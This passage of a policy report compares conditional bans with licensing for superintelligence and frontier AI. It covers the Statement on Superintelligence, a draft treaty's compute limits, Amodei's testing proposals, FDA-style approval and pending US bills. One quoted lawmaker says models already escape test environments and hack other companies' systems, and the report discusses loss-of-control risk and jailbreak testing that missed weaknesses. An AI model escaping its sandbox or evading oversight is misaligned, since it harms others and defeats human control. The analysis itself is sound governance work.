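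These results should be applied carefully when the possible harm is extreme. If a bad product does a million times as much harm as a good one does good, the evaluator must be about 99.9999% sure that a product is good before approving it, and a company may not think it worth seeking approval. Research in the model is also harmless, whereas Ball's objection to a ban on superintelligence was that somebody might have to build much of the dangerous thing to study it. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor like Brill could profit from Arden's test. Approval in the model is also irreversible, although *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) later studied approval together with withdrawal and liability.

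### Using both

A legislature could combine the two forms by forbidding all flash boilers until the Boiler Office finds that engineers can build a safe one, and then allowing only models the Office has licensed. In the example of the ten unsafe systems, a class-wide test followed by ten separate tests would reduce the chance of any unsafe release to 0.02 × 0.18, or about 0.4%, if all the errors were independent. If the same blind spot affected both stages, the chance would remain 2%.

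The combination also helps in the reversed example, because the one unsafe product still has to pass its own test when the class ban ends. But the nine safe ones have to wait for the ban to end and then for their licenses.

Germany's law on weapons of war already combines the two forms, since it rules out permits for some categories of weapon and lets the government grant them for others. The rule on young men's travel combines them in the opposite order, first requiring individual permits and then exempting everybody.

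But a combined rule doesn't remove the legal difference. If only the legislature can end the first stage, a company's right to an answer has no effect until the legislature acts. Drafters could avoid this by giving an agency both decisions, letting anyone apply for the class-wide finding and setting a deadline for it. That would work well enough for a thousand-hour boiler test, but it would be more awkward for a condition like the strong public support required by the Statement on Superintelligence, which elected legislators have a better claim to judge than an agency does.

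## The case for prohibiting first

People who want to ban superintelligence don't necessarily want to ban other technologies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to halt progress toward it, but they write that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". They make an exception because they think a failure could kill everyone, and because nobody, including the officials who would have to license such a system, knows how to make it safe.

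### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute issued the best-known call for a ban, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In one sentence, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

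By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signatories listed by Hardin include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

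The signatories had different reasons for signing. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark said that Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, that Bannon worried about workers who would have to live on handouts, and that religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. A proof that people could control superintelligence might satisfy Mullen without answering the others' objections. The public buy-in condition gives those objections some weight.

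The institute also released a national US poll. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark restated the last figure as 95% of Americans who "don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes further than the reported figures, since someone who doesn't support the status quo may want a slower race or have no opinion.

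The 64% figure is better evidence for the ban, but it measures support for imposing one, while the second condition requires support for lifting it. To show that support, a government would need another poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. The statement doesn't specify which of these would be enough, or which country's public would have to agree.

It would be just as hard to certify a scientific consensus. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what governments should ask a council of experts. They could ask how likely a catastrophe would be over the next 25 years if the limits ended. But a government that worried more about unemployment than the council did, or was more willing to take risks, might refuse to join an agreement that let the council decide. Governments could instead give the council a list of technical problems and end the halt when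 researchers had solved them, though they would first have to agree on the list.

The statement also leaves open what rule, if any, would follow the ban. Tegmark defends this vagueness as deliberate. He compared it to early demands for a ban on child pornography, which people could support before anyone had settled whether a child was someone under 16 or under 18. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, recounts an earlier online exchange in which Tegmark made the same argument about child labor. Ball answered that such restrictions are far easier to put into practice.

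Another difference is that campaigners against child labor and child pornography wanted permanent bans, so nobody had to work out how to lift them. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just read "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition about waiting for proof of safety, because he couldn't see how the necessary research could go on. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI. He had imagined that the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

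The blogger thezvi, who also signed the statement, interprets it narrowly, as a call for nobody to take a step with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions. On this reading, ordinary AI development could continue, so people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect the ban to have few drawbacks for now.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted a full agreement with fifteen articles (2025) to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would do the daily work.

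The treaty would limit training, the computation that sets a model's internal numbers. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
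| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as medical technology |

For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ceiling would be 10^23 FLOP.

The middle row describes a license. The developer hands over its code, gives inspectors supervised access to its data, and waits for an answer. Either inspector may refuse, and the article sets no deadline for a decision. So even this ban includes a permit system, though the permits cover only runs that the drafters think are probably harmless.

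The treaty's upper limit is low enough that it would have forbidden the training run for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and had already taken place when Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty. They would rather limit what a system can do than how much computing goes into it, but they say nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

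A limit on computing alone would wear out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would match today's run of 10^24 after n years, where

3^n = 100, so n ≈ 4.2.

The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it.

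People could go on using existing AI systems. Developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, and factories could still make AI chips if inspectors tracked them.

To check compliance, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Running continuously, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who hid a cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the upper limit only very slowly.

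Inspectors would watch how the larger clusters are used, and governments would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Members would start with sanctions against a country or company that tried to build superintelligence anyway, and as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb its data centers.

### How the halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, but leave the details open. The conditions include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project.

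The draft's articles on revision and duration make the treaty permanent and let an executive council change it by consensus, but they do not contain this list. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to agree to a change. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

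Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A deadlock would tend to end the halt under Finke's plan but prolong it under Scher's.

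An end date has its own problems. Finke points out that companies confident the limits would expire could spend the five years preparing to race, and that opponents of the limits would know when to lobby. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

### What campaigners and legislators ask for

The main demand of the campaign group PauseAI, set out in its *Theory of Change*, is a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". PauseAI (2024) proposes an international agency to approve large training runs and model deployments. The agency could allow training of a general system more powerful than GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model from 2023, only if somebody could guarantee the system's safety. A later version, PauseAI (2025), replaced the reference to GPT-4 in the headline demand with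 "the most powerful general AI systems".

PauseAI wants the agency never to approve such systems if their safety proves impossible to guarantee. But if one company could guarantee its model's safety, and the democratic control was in place, the agency could let that company proceed while the others waited. Because each applicant would be judged separately, PauseAI's pause looks much like a license with a very high standard. In 2026 PauseAI described the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal".

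Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). It would also pause other advanced AI, but only until the government has established regulations.

In September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI. Its stated purpose, in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is "to achieve and maintain the effective prevention" of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

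### Why not just require a license?

Tegmark's main argument is that some mistakes can't be corrected. He thinks it was sensible to invent fire and cars first and add fire codes and seatbelts after accidents. But hydrogen bombs are too destructive for that approach, so nobody lets shops sell them. Tegmark considers superintelligence more dangerous still, because some people would survive even a nuclear war.

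The strength of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence without regulation at over 90%. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at perhaps 0.01%, and doubted that a company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released it either if they had known about the harm. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything.

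A licensing law also forbids a system until a regulator approves it, so supporters of a ban need a reason to distrust the regulator's approval. One reason is that current tests can miss serious weaknesses. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. They often succeeded, but nobody did so on all ten test cases. Within five days of the system's public release, several people had succeeded on all ten. A regulator that required only that no tester succeed on all ten would have approved the system on the basis of the trial.

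Those tests were run on a finished system, but Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. Testing a system's safety before it exists is harder and may not be possible. They also doubt that regulators would know what to look for. However, a regulator that knows its tests are poor could refuse every application.

Supporters can answer that an office may find it hard to keep refusing applications. Each one comes from a company that has spent a lot of money and has lawyers, investors and perhaps a deadline on its side. The official has to find something wrong with each model, and new applications keep arriving. Under a class-wide ban there are no applications to approve. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would resist short-term pressure to weaken it because every change needs the agreement of both leading governments.

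An ordinary statute would give less protection, because a legislature can repeal its own ban by majority vote, and companies lobby legislators and presidents as well as agencies. A single telephone call from David Sacks persuaded President Trump to postpone an order on voluntary testing. Pressure can also make an agency more likely to refuse approval. Ball feared that a board with union representatives would block a useful model because it might displace jobs.

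### Definitions, monopolies and rivals

Ball illustrated his objection about definitions with an imagined future GPT-7 that solves old mathematical problems, advances several sciences, and reasons about law and writes code better than any human. It didn't seem inherently dangerous to him, but a law against superintelligence might well forbid it. Tegmark responded by proposing to write the law around harms instead of defining superintelligence.

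Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could check a proposed training run against that definition, so their treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the rule much easier to apply, but much of Ball's point still stands, because the limits would probably stop his harmless GPT-7 too. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some beneficial AI.

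Ball also argued that whichever group was allowed to do research under a ban would hold a monopoly. He feared "a global governmental cartel" and said tyranny worried him more than losing the AI race to China.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more. They argue that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave between one and ten people in control of it. Their treaty would also let some safety research continue, since the technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations. But one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is a single global project, which is close to what Ball fears. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one member state, and that governments might never agree to create it.

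The last objection is that rivals abroad may not comply. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on superintelligence and legal personality, makes the general point that prohibition seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban in one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

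Tegmark thinks China would stop for its own reasons, because the Communist Party would not let a company build something that could overthrow it. Miotti (2026) likewise argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But self-interest would lead governments to stop only if they believed the danger was real. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

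Proposals to prohibit first rely on the supply of chips to restrain countries outside the treaty. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore track new chips and deny them to those countries. If that failed, members could threaten force. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack on a data center as a provocation, but a country that never signed would not be bound by that promise and might retaliate.

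A licensing system would face many of the same problems. A company willing to train a banned model in secret could also train an unlicensed one in secret, and US licensing rules wouldn't bind a laboratory in another country. PauseAI's approval agency would need chip tracking, data center inspections and whistleblowers, just as Scher's treaty would. Inspectors might have a harder job under licensing, because if they found a very large training run, they would have to check whether it was licensed and whether the developer was following the license's terms. Under the treaty, the size of the run would be enough to show that it was illegal, unless the technical body had made an exception.

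## The case for approving models one by one, and the case against both

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with campaigners for a ban that AI could one day threaten humanity. But he wants the government to check models individually, not to stop the whole field. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy depends on but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He would base AI regulation on the approach of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airplane designs.

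### Amodei's proposals

Amodei did not always want binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write good ones, and that an early law might create useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. It supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to go further, and his main example is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

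Under the June proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for these four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

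Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company framework with the same title as the essay, would apply the rules to models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Anthropic's rules would not require testing DeepSeek's V3, a model the treaty would have forbidden. A fixed threshold would also become less effective over time. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, in about a year a training run the size of V3's could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

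The comparison with airplanes is also inexact. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of airplane until the FAA has certified it, so if the FAA never answers, the airplane stays on the ground. Amodei asks for a power to block releases, so a company could apparently release its model if officials did nothing after the tests.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside AI companies with nearly as much access as employees. The government could also block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people directing the work.

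These additions bring Amodei closer to the supporters of a ban. A power over training can stop a system before it exists, which Scher and colleagues want and a rule about release can't do. The wait is a short moratorium that applies to one company at a time and ends automatically, whether or not anyone has shown that the new model is safe.

But Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed that. In June he also acknowledged that AI might soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need tougher measures. Tegmark already compares superintelligence with hydrogen bombs. So they disagree partly about when AI becomes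 that dangerous, and they might want similar rules once they agreed that it had.

Anthropic's lobbying has made some people doubt how strict a law the company wants. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

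A pandemic or a long failure of the power grid would easily exceed these numbers, but showing in advance that one particular model threatens that much harm would be harder. Under a power to block, the government would normally have to show this, whereas under an approval rule the company would have to show that its model was safe enough.

### What an approval agency would need

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined in *An FDA for AI?* whether drug-style approval could work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as a regulator requiring a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and using the results to decide whether to allow that step.

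This definition requires both the tests and the veto. Governments often adopt one without the other. A 2023 executive order, for instance, made AI developers report certain test results to the government, but nobody had to approve their models. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company tests more. The regulator can also insist on particular methods, because it can refuse approval to a company that ignores them.

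A company that expects to apply again has a further reason to behave well. Drug companies make much of their money from new products, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they next apply. The incentive should be even stronger for AI developers, who release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Even if the agency decided every application overnight, companies would still bear most of the expense.

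They then list what makes approval workable for drugs. The regulator has to be able to identify the product, which is easy with drugs because the product is a molecule. They say approval fits AI badly partly because the product is hard to define. A developer can train a model further after release, give it new tools or let many copies work together. Any of these might make it more dangerous, so an agency would have to decide which changes require a new application. If every small change required one, the agency would get more applications than it could handle, but a company could get a weak version approved and then improve it if no change did.

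A regulator also has to know who is developing products and whether they have tested them, which is easier when there aren't too many companies. Only a few companies can afford the enormous data centers needed to train the largest AI models. But several companies may share the work on one AI product, with one training the model, another adapting it and a third selling it. AI models are also easier to keep secret than medicines. A company that hid a new medicine would struggle to sell it, since insurers and hospitals would not pay for it, but an AI company can profit from a model that it uses only internally.

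The regulator must also know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so toxicologists know how to measure liver damage and estimate how often a drug will cause it. With AI, Carpenter and Ezell see "Knightian uncertainty", which is too deep for anyone to put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. The trial Finke described shows how this could mislead an agency, since members of the public quickly did what the testers had failed to do.

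The last problem is that an AI system can harm people who never used it, possibly while its developer is still testing it. A dangerous drug in a clinical trial mostly harms the volunteers who take it, and the regulator can stop the trial. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in November that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An agency that first looks at a model shortly before its release would be too late to prevent harm during testing.

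Carpenter and Ezell think that a simple copy of drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly, but that better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of the problems. Most of these problems would also affect a conditional ban. If scientists can't measure the risk of a single model, they can hardly certify that a whole field has become safe. But a ban needs good tests only when somebody wants to lift it, while an approval agency needs them for every application from the first day.

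### The case for neither

Dean Ball, who argued against Tegmark's ban, doesn't want an approval agency either. He prefers using the law to respond to harms over trying to predict them. In the American system, people who are harmed can sue the company responsible, and legislators can write narrower rules once they know what went wrong. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, and no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous.

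Liability works less well for extreme losses, as Ball himself conceded. Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage, in billions of dollars, is

0.01 × 5,000 = 50.

But the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

0.01 × 500 = 5.

If a $20 billion safeguard would remove the danger, society should want the company to buy it, but the company would save money by taking the risk. A legislature could require insurance, but insurers also have limited funds, and nobody would be left to sue if the disaster killed everyone.

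A legislature can use both liability and approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval often exists alongside other kinds of regulation. For example, a patient can sue over a drug that needed approval before it went on sale.

Ball also worries that an industry or profession that feared competition from AI could lobby an approval agency to refuse a useful model. In his example, union representatives block a model because it threatens jobs. Amodei's proposal partly answers this, because job losses are not among the four risks for which the government could block a model. But an official who wanted to protect jobs might still cite cybersecurity as the reason for a refusal. A narrow list of risks works better if a company can challenge a refusal in court and the agency has to publish its evidence.

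Companies can also come to influence the agency that regulates them. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Established AI companies might well welcome rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies, but a company that grew past them would face standards that its largest competitors had probably helped to shape.

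Ball's broadest objection is that deciding who may build or release powerful AI gives a government too much power. That is a serious worry, but a government could gain this power even without a licensing law. No such law existed when the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. A licensing law could at least make officials apply a published standard and give reasons that a court could review.

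Sacks has also objected that government review would delay American companies while they compete with Chinese ones. How much a delay matters depends on whether it holds up development or only release. Suppose every American model has to wait 90 days before release, but its developer can use it internally in the meantime. Customers would get each model three months late, but the developer wouldn't fall further behind with each new one.

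The delays from Amodei's proposed wait could add up, because developers would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next. Over four generations of much stronger models, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 240 to 360 days. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so two waits of 90 days could use up the whole lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Amodei also wants to keep limiting China's access to advanced chips and to seek an agreement with China on safety. If these efforts succeeded, they would reduce the disadvantage of waiting.

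Amodei shares some of the concern about slow agencies. In the same essay where he calls for tests of AI models, he complains that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and asks regulators to speed up reviews of medicines that AI helps to discover.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see licensing, export controls and bans on openly downloadable models as attempts to limit how many people can get powerful AI. They expect such limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Limits could also leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw affects everyone who relies on them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, with defenses that work no matter who has the technology. For example, programmers can use AI to find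 and fix weaknesses in software before criminals exploit them.

A policy can also combine resilience with approval. Half of Anthropic's framework is about resilience, including screening orders for synthetic genes and replacing outdated software in power grids and hospitals. But Anthropic admits that it has fewer ideas for making society resilient to a loss of control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they consider this risk very speculative. For people who consider it likely, resilience will offer the least reassurance about their main fear.

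### The White House in 2026

Officials close to President Trump disagreed about how strictly to control AI models. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared vetting them to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. The voluntary order that Trump postponed in May, after the call from Sacks, was much weaker than such an approval process.

The order Trump signed on June 2 kept the arrangement voluntary, with a 30-day window. Amodei welcomed the order as a small step toward a larger role for government, but asked for more.

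The order also has a clause stating that nothing in the same section authorizes mandatory licensing. Officials therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for a licensing system, but the clause doesn't stop them from creating one under some other authority. It also doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, which no executive order could do. Axios reported that the order ruled out a mandatory licensing requirement, and some accounts mistakenly call the clause a ban on licensing.

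The administration soon went beyond a voluntary window. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote on December 4 that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. They also reported that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This seems to partly confirm Sacks's fear that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing. It also suggests that without a statute, developers may face the burdens of licensing without a right to a decision.

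### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress began with proposals that dealt more with information about models than with permission to release them. On July 23, the Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart". The bill would have required developers to report incidents and publish information about their models, and developers above a certain size to submit to independent audits.

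The July bill included a license, but not for AI models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would license the private organizations that check developers' safety practices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

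In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

By early December there were three main proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer; and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

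For each proposal, the table gives answers to the six questions from the start of the report. The answers on timing and silence follow from how each proposal works and from general administrative law, so a provision in a final bill could change them.

| Question | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | A developer must seek approval for its model | A developer needs no approval, but must let government evaluators test the model | A developer needs no approval, but independent organizations check it |
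| Who decides? | The new regulator | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Department |
| By what standard? | The regulator's requirements for advanced models | Safety standards that the government sets, and whether the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Whether the model is dangerous enough to block; there are no binding federal safety standards |
| By when? | Within a reasonable time, unless the law sets a deadline | No decision is due unless the government wants to block the model | No decision is due unless the government wants to block the model |
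| What holds if the regulator is silent? | The developer may not release the model | The developer may release a model that has gone through the tests and meets the standards | The developer may release the model |
| Can anyone withdraw permission? | Yes, the government can block a dangerous model | Yes, including by emergency order | Yes, the government can block a dangerous model |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full approval regime, and Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime". The revised FRONTIER Act lets the government block models. The SAFE AI Act draft falls between the two. It also relies on a power to block, but a model must first be tested and meet standards, even if its developer only wants to use it internally.

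Suppose that tests of 100 models show 60 to be safe and 10 to be dangerous, and leave the other 30 in doubt. If companies must prove a model safe to get approval, they can release only the 60. If the government must prove a model dangerous to block it, companies can release 90. The two rules differ only over the doubtful models, so the choice between them matters more when the tests are poor.

Suppose 3 of the 30 doubtful models are dangerous. Requiring approval keeps those 3 off the market, along with the 27 safe ones. This is worth doing if a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. The harm could be far greater than that for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but probably wouldn't be for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

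Allowing a release when the regulator misses its deadline has a similar effect if the regulator has too little staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

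If companies submitted 50 models in a year and CAISI could evaluate only 30 on time, the other 20 would reach the public without a finished evaluation under the framework. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, they would have to wait. Understaffing would therefore weaken the framework but make the MONITOR Act stricter, so an AI company would have good reason to lobby for a smaller regulator's budget under the framework and a larger one under the Act.

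A developer waiting for a license under the MONITOR Act would have some protection, because the general duty to decide license applications within a reasonable time would presumably apply to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator could still refuse the license, and even a reasonable time might be too long for a developer whose model would be out of date in six months.

A further provision of the SAFE AI Act draft, separate from approval or blocking, would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The agency could then impose and lift such a ban without a vote in Congress.

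Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the rest took effect, federal protection under the draft would depend largely on whether the Secretary noticed a danger and chose to act.

None of the three proposals was law on December 4, 2026. Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act the day before, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and Maloy was its only Republican backer. Obernolte, who had led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised one. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their proposals.

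## Drug approval in the United States: what follows when applicants are owed an answer

Selling a new medicine in the United States is illegal until the government allows it. *New drugs*, section 355 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to put a new drug into trade between states unless the drug has an approved application. Breaking this rule is a crime, and the Code's *Prohibited acts* puts it in the same list as selling adulterated food.

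US drug law is a conditional ban in form. Yet the drug center of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 37 new medicines in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and Congress didn't have to vote on any of them. People who think a conditional ban is just a license can cite the statute's wording, while those who think the two differ can cite its procedure, under which anyone may apply and the agency has to respond. Congress has rewritten that procedure more than once while leaving the prohibition almost untouched, and it has removed the procedure for one kind of research. Drug law is therefore a good case for studying how much the right to an answer matters.

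### When silence meant yes

Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. No official had to approve a drug before it was sold, although the FDA's history of the 1938 Act calls the requirement pre-market approval. Under section 505 of the original Act (copy posted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), a company sent in its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed that date, to day 180 at the latest. To refuse an application, the government had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

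The company had the burden of proof, because the government had to refuse a drug if the tests didn't show that it was safe. But if the government didn't act within two months, the company could start selling the drug.

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) stopped applications from taking effect automatically. The government had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stayed illegal in the meantime. The prohibition itself barely changed, from requiring an effective application in the 1938 text to requiring an effective approval of one in the 1962 text. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) described the amendments as a move to "affirmative approval".

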